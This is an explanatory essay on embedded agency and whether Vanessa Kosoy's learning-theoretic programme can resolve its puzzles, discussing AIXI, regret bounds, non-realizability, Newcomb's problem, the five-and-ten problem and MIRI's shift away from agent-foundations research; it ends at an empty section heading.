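# Does embedded agency reduce to learning theory? Vanessa Kosoy's position and the case for new foundations

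## Embedded agents, learning theory and the question between them

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot or program that runs on hardware. Most of the mathematics of rational choice describes an agent that is outside its environment, receives observations through one fixed channel and sends actions through another. The study of embedded agency concerns how that mathematics fails when the agent is part of its environment, and what should replace it.

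*Embedded Agency* (2019) is the standard statement of the subject. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote it as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory behind safe AI. They first published the material as online posts under the same title in October and November 2018. They want a theory of belief and choice for agents inside the world that is as solid as the existing one for agents outside it, and they think nobody has one yet.

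Vanessa Kosoy came to AI alignment research around 2016 after more than 15 years in software engineering, and was a research associate at MIRI by 2021. She expects most of the puzzles of embedded agency to become ordinary, if difficult, mathematics once the agent is treated as a learner with provable bounds on its losses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives an overview of this research programme. Alexander Appel is her co-author on infra-Bayesianism, the programme's theory of learning with hypotheses that only partly describe the world.

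### Outside the world and inside it

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He isn't part of the game, so he never has to think about himself.

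Emmy is part of her environment, so she has no function to feed inputs into, and her choice of action is just one more fact about the world. She is smaller than the world and cannot store an exact model of it. She can rebuild herself, for better or worse. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so her parts can break or start to work against her.

Alexei is a dualistic, or Cartesian, agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised a precise theory of such agents and called the agent it describes AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that would have produced exactly its past observations and rewards, given its past actions. It weights each program by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards under those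 weights, assuming it will keep choosing this way until the last step.

AIXI's list contains only computable environments, and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so an environment that contained a second AIXI would be missing from the list. Demski and Garrabrant mean this when they describe the agent as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its world. Most people in the field assume that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth (2025) looked for a solid proof of this, found none, and studied the question with Hutter. Some of the results supported the assumption and others counted against it. It is therefore reasonable to assume that AIXI would fail in Emmy's position, but this has not been proved as a general theorem.

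Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four groups. Decision theory is about what it means to choose the best action when the choice is part of the world and the world may contain copies or predictors of the agent. Embedded world-models must fit inside an agent much smaller than the world they describe. Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor, or a later version of oneself, that is more intelligent and still pursues the original goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the agent's parts from becoming optimizers with other aims. They warn against treating the four as separate problems, because people working on one tend to encounter the others.

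### Regret, with two slot machines

A learner here is an agent that does not know at the start which environment it is in. Its hypothesis class is the set of environment descriptions it considers. Its policy determines what it does after every possible history of observations. The simplest interesting case is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") whose payout rates the player doesn't know.

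A player has 1,000 pulls on two arms. The left arm pays a coin on 60% of pulls and the right arm on 40%. Someone who knew the rates would pull left every time and earn 600 coins on average, while someone who alternated would average 500. Regret is how much less an agent earns than the best policy for the true environment would have, so the alternating player's regret is 100 coins.

A more sensible player tries each arm 50 times and then stays with whichever paid more, choosing at random if they tie. The 50 trials of the right arm cost 10 coins in expectation. The player also has about a 2% chance of settling on the right arm through bad luck, in which case the remaining 900 pulls cost another 180 coins. That risk adds about 4 coins in expectation, so the expected regret is roughly 14.

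In symbols, following *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), expected regret after T pulls is

T·μ* − E[μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μ(a_t) is the average payout of the arm the player chose on pull t.

The figure of 14 applies to one particular pair of payout rates, whereas a regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret that holds for every environment in the hypothesis class. If the class contains every possible pair of rates, the try-then-commit player does worst when one arm always pays and the other never does. The player then wastes 50 pulls and loses 50 coins, so 50 is a regret bound for that policy over 1,000 pulls.

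This policy does worse in longer games. If the trial period stays at 50 pulls per arm, the 2% chance of settling on the wrong arm makes regret grow in proportion to the number of pulls. Better policies explore more in longer games. For K arms and T pulls, the textbook bound on regret is of order √(KT) (Slivkins 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). Leaving constants aside, for two arms that is about 45 coins over a thousand pulls and about 1,400 over a million. The player learns in the sense that the loss per pull falls from 4.5% of a coin to 0.14%, and keeps falling towards zero as the game gets longer.

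On any single bandit, a good algorithm does much better than this in the long run, with regret that grows only as the logarithm of T. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) explains that the worst-case regret over all bandits is substantially larger because, for any length of game, some bandit has two arms whose average rewards are too close to tell apart easily.

AIXI has no such guarantee. It is designed to do best on average over a weighted list of environments, but it can still do badly in the environment it is actually in. Kosoy wants guarantees that hold in each environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also concedes that no agent can have a regret bound over all computable environments, since some contain traps, meaning losses from which the agent can never recover.

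### When the truth is not on the list

A regret bound covers only the environments in the hypothesis class. A learning problem is realizable when some member of the class describes the true environment exactly, and non-realizable when none does. Learning can fail badly in the non-realizable case, even when the task is as simple as predicting coin flips.

Suppose a Bayesian learner gives a prior probability of one half to each of two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The true rate is 55%. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis, because 0.8 is twice 0.4. Each tail triples the odds in favour of the 40% hypothesis, because 0.6 is three times 0.2. After 100 flips with 55 heads, the odds favour the 40% hypothesis by about 82,000 to 1, because 45 triplings outweigh 55 doublings.

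The learner is now almost certain that tails is the likelier side, and it is wrong. If it bets one coin on tails at even money a hundred times, it expects to gain 20 coins but will lose 10 on average. More data makes it more confident in this mistake, because in the long run the odds for the 40% hypothesis grow without limit.

This is uncomfortable because the learner has broken no rule. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Bayesian updating keeps a guarantee even when the true hypothesis is not on the learner's list. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the learner's total score never falls more than log(1/π(h)) below that of any hypothesis h on the list, where π(h) is the prior probability of h. Here that bound is one bit over the entire run of flips, however long, so the learner predicts almost exactly as well as its better hypothesis, but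 betting on that hypothesis loses money.

Anything stronger than this relative guarantee can fail. In the non-realizable case, they note, the learner's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, its confidence may not match how often it is right, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify hidden causes. The known results about the quality of AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

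Adding 55% to the list solves the problem for the coin, but Emmy can't add an exact description of her world to her own list. That description would have to include an exact description of her, plus everything else, and she would have to store it in some part of herself. Kosoy agrees, and she gave the same reason in terms of computation in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent, and the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis class. The two sides disagree about whether a better theory of learning can account for this limit.

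### A world that predicts the agent

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969, is the standard test for decision theories in a world that contains a predictor. A player may take either the first of two boxes alone or both. The first box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the second holds $1,000. Before the player chooses, a very reliable predictor, usually called Omega, forecasts the choice and puts the million in the first box only if it forecasts that the player will take that box alone.

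| | Omega forecast "first box only" | Omega forecast "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the first box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, because the money is already in place and the player's choice can't change it. But if Omega is right 99% of the time, players who take one box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever Omega's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, still recommends taking both.

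The puzzle belongs with embedded agency because Omega has a model of the player, which is only possible if the player is part of the world and others can study it. Kosoy also argues that if Omega predicts the agent, the agent cannot predict Omega, because each would have to simulate the other in an endless loop. On this view, the true environment is outside the agent's hypothesis class, so problems with predictors are a special case of non-realizability. If that is right, one theory might handle both the coin and the boxes.

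### What "reduces to learning theory" could mean

The claim that embedded agency reduces to learning theory could mean several things, some of which require much more proof than others.

Kosoy does not hold the strong claim, which is that the known algorithms and bounds of learning theory are enough to resolve the puzzles of an agent inside its environment. The coin example counts against that claim, because the known bounds for agents that act mostly assume realizability, which an embedded agent can't have. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists non-realizability among the unsolved problems and describes the theory of non-realizable settings as much less developed for agents whose actions change their environment than for plain prediction.

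The middle claim is that an extended theory of learning suffices. It keeps the core of the subject, an uncertain agent and a proven limit on its regret, but changes what counts as a hypothesis. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the set. This is close to Kosoy's own position. With enough extensions, however, "learning theory" could become just another name for new foundations, making the dispute merely verbal. The dispute remains real as long as the extensions have some motive other than the puzzle at hand and the regret bound is what settles the puzzle. If someone has to decide the right choice in Newcomb's problem first and then build that answer into the definition of regret, the problem has not been reduced to learning theory.

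On the weak claim, learnability is only a constraint. Whatever the right account of choice or self-reference is, an agent that starts out ignorant must be able to learn from experience to act on it. One can accept this and still think that most of the work is on problems other than learnability. The weak claim is compatible with everything in Demski and Garrabrant's paper.

This report counts a problem as solved when someone has stated it formally and proved that some agent meets the stated requirement, under assumptions that an agent inside its world could satisfy. The agent need not be practical to run. Demski and Garrabrant say they want understanding rather than usable code, and Kosoy also puts the guarantee before the efficient algorithm. But the assumptions limit what a proof establishes. On AXRP, Kosoy took solving a decision problem to mean that the agent can build a model of it that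 leads to the right actions, and the easiest case to picture was an agent playing the same game over and over. Applying a proof for the repeated game to a choice that comes only once needs a separate argument.

To dissolve a problem is to show that it rests on a mistaken framing and so needs no answer. Demski and Garrabrant consider the suggestion that agents simply invent their "what if I did otherwise" judgments, so there are no correct ones to find. They reply that this doesn't remove the mystery, because intelligent agents in the real world do something when they decide, and we still lack an account of it. A successful dissolution must give that account without using the suspect concept, not just call the question confused.

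All other problems are open, including those that have a promising but informal proposed solution and those whose only proofs assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers.

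## The case that embeddedness needs new foundations

Demski and Garrabrant think that approximating the standard theory of rational choice isn't enough for embedded agents, although engineers use plenty of other ideal theories this way when they require too much computation to run exactly. An embedded agent has to do some of what AIXI does, such as shifting its trust between hypotheses as evidence comes in, and an approximation may work for that part. But it also faces problems "that are different in kind", which an approximate answer to AIXI's problem doesn't address.

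### No function to maximize

Most formal accounts of choice use one basic operation, arg max f(a). It takes a function f that gives the value of each possible action a, and returns the action with the highest value. Alexei has such a function, but Emmy doesn't, because a complete description of her world would include only the action she takes and not what would have happened if she had taken another.

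She might try to recover the function from probabilities, by asking how good the world tends to be given that she takes action A. That works only while she is unsure what she will do. If she is certain that she won't take A, then P(A) = 0, and the probability of any result B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0,

which has no value. Standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent that knows its own program should therefore already know what the program will output. Real agents can't work out everything that follows from what they know, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this doesn't remove the problem. Such an agent may still happen to work out its own next move.

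Emmy's size causes a different failure, because she can't hold an exact description of a world that includes her. A Bayesian starts with every possibility on the list and removes those the evidence rules out. Emmy has to think of possibilities that weren't on her list, and Bayesian updating has no step for that. The usual argument for Bayesian updating is that an agent that updates in any other way will do things on Monday that work, at least a little, against what it does on Tuesday. If Emmy can't follow the Bayesian rule, she needs some other reason to expect her later self to cooperate with her.

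### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the missing function with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should take the ten. They describe a reasonable-looking agent that takes the five, however long it thinks.

The agent is a program with access to its own source code and the code of its universe. The universe pays $10 if the agent outputs 10 and $5 if it outputs 5. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I output 5, I get x, and if I output 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. One would expect the search to fail, since $10 is more than $5.

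Let P be the statement "if the agent outputs 5, it gets $5, and if the agent outputs 10, it gets $0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose P has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it, and because 5 is greater than 0, the agent outputs 5.
2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not output 10. In logic, an "if … then" statement whose "if" part is false counts as true whatever comes after the "then". So the second half of P is true as well.
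4. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. All of this follows from the two programs, so the agent can prove it too.
5. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 applies here. If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□P → P) → □P.
6. So P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent never believes anything false. It acts on P because P is provable, and P is true because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. A shorter search might miss the proof, and the agent would then take the ten by default, so extra thinking time does harm here.

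The problem doesn't depend on the default, which can look like a cheat because it makes the program treat the two bills differently. The problem also arises if the agent looks for any proof of what each action yields and takes the action with the higher yield. In the simple universe above, the shortest proof is not spurious, and the agent takes the ten. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to analyse. If the universe behaves identically but has more convoluted code, the non-spurious proof gets longer and the agent finds a spurious one first.

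Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem remains even though hardware can fail and no real agent is ever certain what it will do. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. Second, the possibility of hardware faults gives the probabilities definite values, but those values describe what happens to a broken agent, which is the wrong sort of alternative to consider. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects that it would be insane if it turned right, and concludes that turning right is a bad idea.

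A better repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability, at moments it can't predict. If it could tell when it was about to explore, it could treat the results as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Exploration works in repeated rounds of five-and-ten, because taking the ten at random a few times is enough to show the agent that it pays ten.

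It works less well for an applicant to a security job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code. To put numbers on Demski and Garrabrant's example, suppose an honest day's work pays $200 and a theft brings in another $1,000. An agent that steals only on rare random days still looks honest at the interview and gets the job. It earns $1,200 on days with a theft and $200 on days without. If it concludes that it should steal regularly, the next interviewer foresees the thefts and rejects it, so it earns nothing. The $1,200 is an accurate measure of what an unpredictable theft earns, but it misleads the agent about what a policy of theft would earn.

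The five-and-ten proof rules out one agent design, and that agent can avoid the problem by exploring when the game repeats. The guard's case is still a problem because something in the world responds to what kind of agent it is dealing with. This makes the case similar to Newcomb's problem, and much of the dispute with Kosoy is about whether a better theory of learning can handle such cases.

### No outside standpoint

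People have no trouble choosing a ten-dollar bill over a five. When asked what would happen if they took the five, they may say something absurd ("I'd have to be blind"), but they still see that taking the five would be worse. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making does something we don't yet understand.

"Embedded Agency" also explains that the right answer looks so easy because whoever poses a decision problem is outside it. That person describes a universe with a hole in it, puts an agent in the hole, and tries another agent if the first does badly. This supplies the function from choices to results that Emmy lacks, and most of the difficulty is in dividing the world this way. The agent in the hole can't replace itself and watch what happens, so it can't observe how the world depends on its choice.

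The argument applies to choosing how to think as well as to choosing actions. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a definition of intelligence for agents embedded in space and time. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, the definition relies on a super-intelligent designer outside the universe, who selects an agent to place in it. It specifies which agent the designer should pick, but gives no method to an agent that is already in the universe and has to decide how to reason with the memory and time it has.

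One reader, commenting on *Embedded World-Models*, one of the original 2018 posts, thought that this argument rules out more than Demski and Garrabrant want. Theories of ideal rationality typically recommend searching the set of all strategies that an agent could actually run, then following the best one or some weighted mixture. But the search itself is usually too large for the agent to run, so it isn't in the set. Any averaging over hypotheses that an agent can really perform happens inside a single runnable strategy, so the ideal theory adds only the part that nobody can run. A very successful chess player will often make the same moves as someone who consulted every chess player and weighted their advice by past results, but it doesn't follow that the player is approximately doing that. On this view, it isn't sensible to want "the same sort of theory, but for embedded agents."

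Another commenter answered that searching every line of play to the end of a chess game is hopeless, but searching a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a simple rule works quite well and is recognizably a cut-down version of the ideal. The first reader replied that many approximations can lead to the same ideal, as many infinite series add up to π, that some are poor when cut short, and that the ideal doesn't explain which ones are good. This is a fair point against one kind of solution, but it doesn't challenge the diagnosis. The reader agreed that theories built for an outside judge don't carry over to Emmy, and doubted only that their replacement would resemble them.

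### What would count as an answer

Demski and Garrabrant think a model can be useful even if nobody could ever run it, as long as it explains something that also happens in programs people can run. They illustrate this standard with an argument in which a programmer complains that a theorist's model can't be run, and the theorist replies that it was never meant to be. AIXI meets the standard for Alexei. Nobody can compute it, but it makes Demski and Garrabrant feel that they really understand how he works, and they want the same for Emmy.

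They add a qualification that partly answers the reader's objection. Sometimes the feature that makes a model impossible to run also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain. AIXI's size is an example, because AIXI succeeds by being far bigger than the world it learns about. A solution may therefore use an unrealistic amount of computation, but it must still treat the agent as a small part of its world. For the five-and-ten problem, it would have to give the agent a way to work out what would happen if it took the other bill, using only what is available from inside its world.

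Garrabrant, who led MIRI's Agent Foundations team, explained the purpose of the work in a comment on the first post, after a reader asked how much of AI alignment embedded agency covered. Garrabrant gave no percentage, but said that most of the problems were ones the team had already worked on and presented as a list of things worth understanding in order to align AI. The new series presented them as parts of one central mystery. Garrabrant was still trying to find out what the other parts of alignment were.

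Demski and Garrabrant say much the same in their paper, partly to prevent a misreading. They worry that developers will build powerful systems using basic concepts of agency that stop working once the agent is part of the world. They don't expect a future AI to fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals", or to run on formal logic like the agent that takes the five. They compare their research to science and most other alignment work to engineering. Engineers start from what a system must do and reason back to a plan, whereas Demski and Garrabrant start from whatever confuses them and build up understanding, hoping that alignment eventually becomes manageable. Garrabrant conceded in his comment that such work is more likely to help if there is plenty of time.

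All this assumes that there is a general theory to find. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by a researcher in the field, disputes that assumption and gives a probability of about 65% that the claim in its title is simply wrong. It argues that economics, game theory, statistics and learning theory already supply most of the necessary concepts. Agency may be like biological life, which has some common principles but many different mechanisms, and a single elegant theory need not cover every agent with limited resources. A commenter replied that flaws in one theory usually mean there is a better one to find, and that a good theory of limited agents should reduce to the existing theory as the limits are removed. The researcher answered that this describes what such a theory would look like if it existed, but doesn't show that it does.

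Neither side of that exchange has a proof. The objection applies to Kosoy as much as to MIRI. The essay names her and Appel as exceptions who tackle the whole confusion directly, and recommends that they continue because they are so good at it.

### Where learning fits

The MIRI view draws on learning theory rather than rejecting it. The paper opens with the question of what it means to build a learning agent, and its discussion of world-models starts with realizability. It also builds on logical induction, a method for learning about mathematics.

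In an online discussion in 2019, Demski went further and argued that a decision theory leaves out how the agent learns to act if it treats the agent's beliefs as finished and only specifies the best action. An agent that can't work out all the consequences of what it knows may get any particular decision wrong, however good its design. We can reasonably require only that the agent improves over time, as long as nothing kills it first. Demski also admitted a weakness of this approach: guarantees about the long run may not cover finite problems.

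This is close to Kosoy's starting point, but she and Demski and Garrabrant still differ on what learning theory can be trusted to supply. Demski and Garrabrant think embeddedness makes learning itself mysterious, because the best account of learning is Bayesian updating over a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. They would need to see an account that works without such a list and also implies that the security guard shouldn't steal.

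### MIRI's work since 2024

MIRI no longer has a team working on these questions. In June 2024, it announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic that this work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI's leadership considered refocusing the team or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both.

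That was a judgment about speed, and it doesn't suggest that anyone at MIRI had come to think the problems were solved or misconceived. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee giving a personal opinion called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found the decision odd for an organization that wants to halt AI development, since the point of a halt is to use the extra time, and this research was an obvious use for it.

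MIRI now works mainly to halt the development of increasingly general AI models. Its *Research* page gives this as its current focus, with technical research on how governments could do it. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), describes the work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks and the need for a global halt. It lists media appearances, a book and papers on governance, but no work on agent foundations.

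In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), written a little over a month after losing the job at MIRI, Demski planned to continue working on agent foundations. The main focus would be tiling, the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as those that make it safe. Demski treats this as a question about trust, because the agent has to rely on a successor whose behaviour it can't predict in detail, and people are in the same position with an AI more capable than they are. Demski also gave up on secrecy, because MIRI had kept much of its research private and Demski had the impression that the lack of outside feedback had slowed it down significantly.

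## Kosoy's case that the puzzles are problems of learning

Kosoy has made her argument in pieces, in online comments, an interview and a long research report. Put together, it has four premises.

1. A realistic agent has to learn its beliefs, so a type of belief makes sense only if some algorithm can learn beliefs of that type.
2. Decision puzzles describe a situation as an outside observer sees it. Before asking what the agent should do, we have to work out what the agent itself could come to believe.
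3. A theory of agents should start from properties that a good agent ought to have, such as a regret bound, and not from a guess about its inner workings, such as a theorem prover.
4. An agent is always simpler than a world that contains it, its predictors and its peers, so embeddedness shows up as non-realizability.

If all four hold, the puzzles of embedded agency become questions about what an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. Kosoy uses "learning" broadly. When a critic of the 2018 version of the programme objected that people avoid disasters by thinking, not just by learning, she answered that she only meant that the agent doesn't know the true environment at the start. It may reason, plan or prove theorems as it learns.

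### Beliefs that an agent could learn

Most decision theories take the agent's beliefs as given, in a particular form. Causal decision theory starts with a diagram of what causes what. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good an outcome they are evidence for, starts with a joint probability distribution over actions and outcomes. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which came out of MIRI and the online community around it, recommends the policy that would have looked best before the agent observed anything. It starts with something like a program for the whole world, in which the agent looks for copies of itself.

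Lukas Finnveden warned in *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019) that no formal theory yet gives the right answer to all the standard toy problems. Kosoy replied that the whole approach is confused, both at MIRI and in academic philosophy, an opinion she called heterodox. She objected that it treats learning a model and acting on the model as separate problems. She thinks they are inseparable, because a kind of model means something only together with a method for learning models of that kind. The player in Newcomb's problem believes that Omega predicts well, and Kosoy asks where that belief came from. If it came from playing many times, even a simple learning algorithm will have learned that taking one box pays more.

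Demski agreed that the two problems belong together, and returned to the point in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. People who apply a decision theory to a puzzle usually assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the puzzle, as if the agent had started out with that prior and immediately faced the problem. A more realistic assumption is that the agent has been around for a while and has learned a fair amount about the world.

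Chris Leong, another reader of Finnveden's post, objected that people can use a model that separates learning from deciding without believing that the two are separate. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, and its formula for the volume of a sphere works whether or not space is. The objection seems right, but it only changes the charge from "confused" to "incomplete". We know why calculus works on a sphere made of grains, because the error shrinks as the grains get smaller. Someone who defends causal diagrams in the same way needs a reason to expect that a learning agent's beliefs will come close to a causal diagram, and that is a question about learning.

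A more serious objection is that the first premise assumes what is at issue. Every learner starts with a prior, and a prior can contain beliefs that no experience will correct. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* imagined an agent whose prior assigns high probability to a God who never intervenes in the world but will reward the agent after death for not eating apples. The agent avoids apples all its life because of a belief it never learned. If evolution or a programmer can give agents such beliefs, a theory of choice has to cover those agents.

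Kosoy concedes that some beliefs may come from the prior and be unlearnable, and insists only that beliefs have a form compatible with learning. The apple belief meets this requirement because it has the form "if I do this, that will follow", which learnable beliefs share. A supposed difference between two beliefs fails the requirement if it could never show up in anything the agent observes, whatever the agent did.

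The concession matters because unlearned beliefs can determine how an agent acts. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers exact copies of an agent that play a game in different roles. Suppose there are two roles, A and B. One joint plan pays $10 to A and nothing to B, and another pays $6 to each. The best policy maximizes the average payoff over the roles, weighted by the probability of being in each. If the probability of being in role A is p, the copies choose the first plan when 10p > 6, or p > 0.6. Kosoy says the agent can't infer p from its observations, so p must come from the prior. She describes it as defining a "notion of fairness".

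Whether a puzzle counts as learnable also depends on which hypotheses the theorist allows. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the player for $100. On tails it pays $1,000,000, but only to a player who would have handed over the $100 on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average, but a player who has just seen heads sees only a request for money. In 2019 Kosoy said that her space of models did not include Omega's dependence on the other outcome, that it was unclear how any agent could learn it from observation, and that perhaps a good agent need not solve this problem. She and Appel then developed a richer kind of hypothesis, and by the 2021 interview on AXRP she counted counterfactual mugging among the problems that infra-Bayesianism solves. So the learnability test doesn't by itself sort puzzles into real and spurious ones.

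### From the observer's view to the agent's

Newcomb's problem includes the claim that Omega can predict the player. This claim is clear as an onlooker's belief, but it is much harder to state from the player's point of view, because the player can't predict Omega.

Kosoy's remedy is to translate Alice's beliefs about the world into what she should expect Bob to learn. Suppose Alice knows that Omega simulates Bob on Monday and fills the first box accordingly, and that Bob chooses on Tuesday. After many rounds, Bob may believe only that the first box is full whenever he takes it alone. Both beliefs describe the same events, but Bob's doesn't include Monday's simulation. The usual argument for taking both boxes, that the money is already in place, relies on Alice's description.

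Sometimes nothing is left of the puzzle after the translation. In a joke she described as half-serious, Kosoy once told Garrabrant about a "predictor" that is a single line of code refusing to cooperate, with a comment claiming that it refuses only because it knows the other player will. Someone reading the code might say that it is predicting, but the other player will never be able to distinguish this program from one that simply refuses.

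Demski accepted that some predictors are too weak to matter, but thought an agent could also learn about the others without having met them. Given time to think, it could practise on smaller problems of the same type and notice, for instance, that deciding early helps when someone is trying to predict it. This fits Kosoy's broad sense of "learning", but it means that what Bob could come to believe depends on how he can reason as well as on what he has seen.

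The same move lets Kosoy treat "what if I did otherwise" judgments as basic. She regards them as the main source of difficulty in decision theory, and thinks the rival theories differ mostly in how they try to define them. From its own point of view, the agent chooses whatever actions it wants, as though it had free will, and each of its hypotheses describes what it would observe after any action. Emmy then has the function from actions to results that Demski and Garrabrant say she lacks. The five-and-ten argument can't begin, because she never tries to deduce her own action from her source code.

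Demski and Garrabrant share part of Kosoy's view, since they too think decision problems seem easy because whoever poses them stands outside the problem. But they would have reason to resist her solution, because explaining counterfactuals requires an account of choice that doesn't rely on them, and Kosoy assumes them from the start. Her approach does provide a way to test them. If a hypothesis is wrong about the result of some action, an agent that trusts it loses reward, and a regret bound limits the total loss. This works well for actions the agent tries from time to time. If the agent never takes an action, its experience can't test the counterfactual, so the answer has to come from the prior or from how the theory handles untested hypotheses.

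### Properties before mechanisms

The agent in the five-and-ten problem is based on a guess that agents work by searching for proofs. Kosoy thinks this is the wrong place to begin. In a 2019 exchange with Demski, she argued that we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but we should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is, because something made us want to study them. She also complained that models based on logic are often hopelessly slow or uncomputable from the start.

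She gives two main reasons for starting with regret bounds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. First, she defines an agent as having learned a fact when it behaves as well as it could given that fact, so a regret bound over a class of environments shows what the agent can learn and how quickly. Second, we only ever see one universe, and doing well on average over many imagined universes doesn't explain why an agent should do well in this one.

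Demski didn't accept the contrast. Demski usually starts from facts about a situation, such as that two agents who can read each other's source code are in something like a repeated game even if they play only once, and thinks a standard of rationality ought to reflect them. Demski thought Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and was looking for algorithms that achieve it, while Demski was still looking for the right notion. Kosoy replied that she did both, and that it was important to keep refining the criterion.

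That narrows the dispute but doesn't end it. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy and Demski considered a player who cares far more about today than about later rounds and so takes both boxes. Demski thought that this player could regret not having a policy of taking one box, and that a proper definition of regret would lead a learner to take one. Kosoy answered that such a policy earns less by the player's own preferences. Demski came to agree for a predictor that learns only from past rounds, but not for one that can read the player's code and foresee the choice. If we define regret so that taking one box comes out best, a proof of low regret can't be our reason for taking one box. Kosoy's method avoids this circularity as long as she settles the measure first and accepts whichever choice does best by it.

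Demski has another reservation, which applies whichever measure is chosen. A learning algorithm might do well on a puzzle by discarding every hypothesis that does badly on it, without showing us what the correct reasoning was. Demski argues that anyone interested in what-if reasoning should want this kind of insight, but doesn't claim that it is likely to be necessary for AI alignment.

Starting from properties also presupposes that general intelligence has a property simple enough to state. Kosoy's evidence for this is that evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. She argued in 2018 that if intelligence were a bundle of unrelated tricks, trial and error on the old tasks would almost never have produced something that also worked on the new ones. One critic thought that the brain looks exactly like a heap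 of heuristics. Another suggested a middle view, that intelligence is a large number of innovations, each of some use across many tasks, much as the human body has many features that help with handling objects. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core (a spine, jointed arms and legs, hands with fingers) and that the rest mostly improves efficiency. She found the middle view plausible enough, but expected only a few of the innovations to matter for the broad kind of guarantee she wants.

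I­t is a reasonable argument for some general competence. It leaves open whether a regret bound is the right description of that competence.

### Smaller than the world

Demski and Garrabrant agree with Kosoy that an agent can't hold an exact model of a world that contains it. Kosoy adds that an agent that tries to be a good Bayesian anyway runs into trouble because it is certain of something false. All its hypotheses are simple enough for it to compute with, so it gives probability 1 to the world being that simple. On AXRP she called this a "dogmatic belief".

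The limit is tighter than storage space alone would suggest. To learn well, the agent must usually be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each of its hypotheses. Finding a good policy is typically much harder than simulating the environment, so the agent could simulate many worlds that are too hard for it to plan in.

But "simple" here refers to computation, and a world that takes a lot of computation to simulate can still have a short description. The laws of physics might fit into a program that Emmy could write down but never finish running. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses agents that use hypotheses of the form "the world behaves as this program does" and treat the program's output as one more thing to learn about. If the world is computable, such an agent can describe it exactly, apart from its uncertainty about computations. Non-realizability remains because the full truth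 about what programs output is uncomputable, but it now concerns mathematics rather than physics. MIRI's researchers had been studying that problem as logical uncertainty.

So the fourth premise is true of any agent that has to plan with all its hypotheses, and it shows that Emmy can't avoid non-realizability. It doesn't show that this is her only problem, and Kosoy doesn't claim that it is. In the interview, Kosoy called embedded agency "closely related" to non-realizability and mentioned a different kind of difficulty: what people value may not be expressible in terms of their inputs and outputs.

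### The 2023 list of problems

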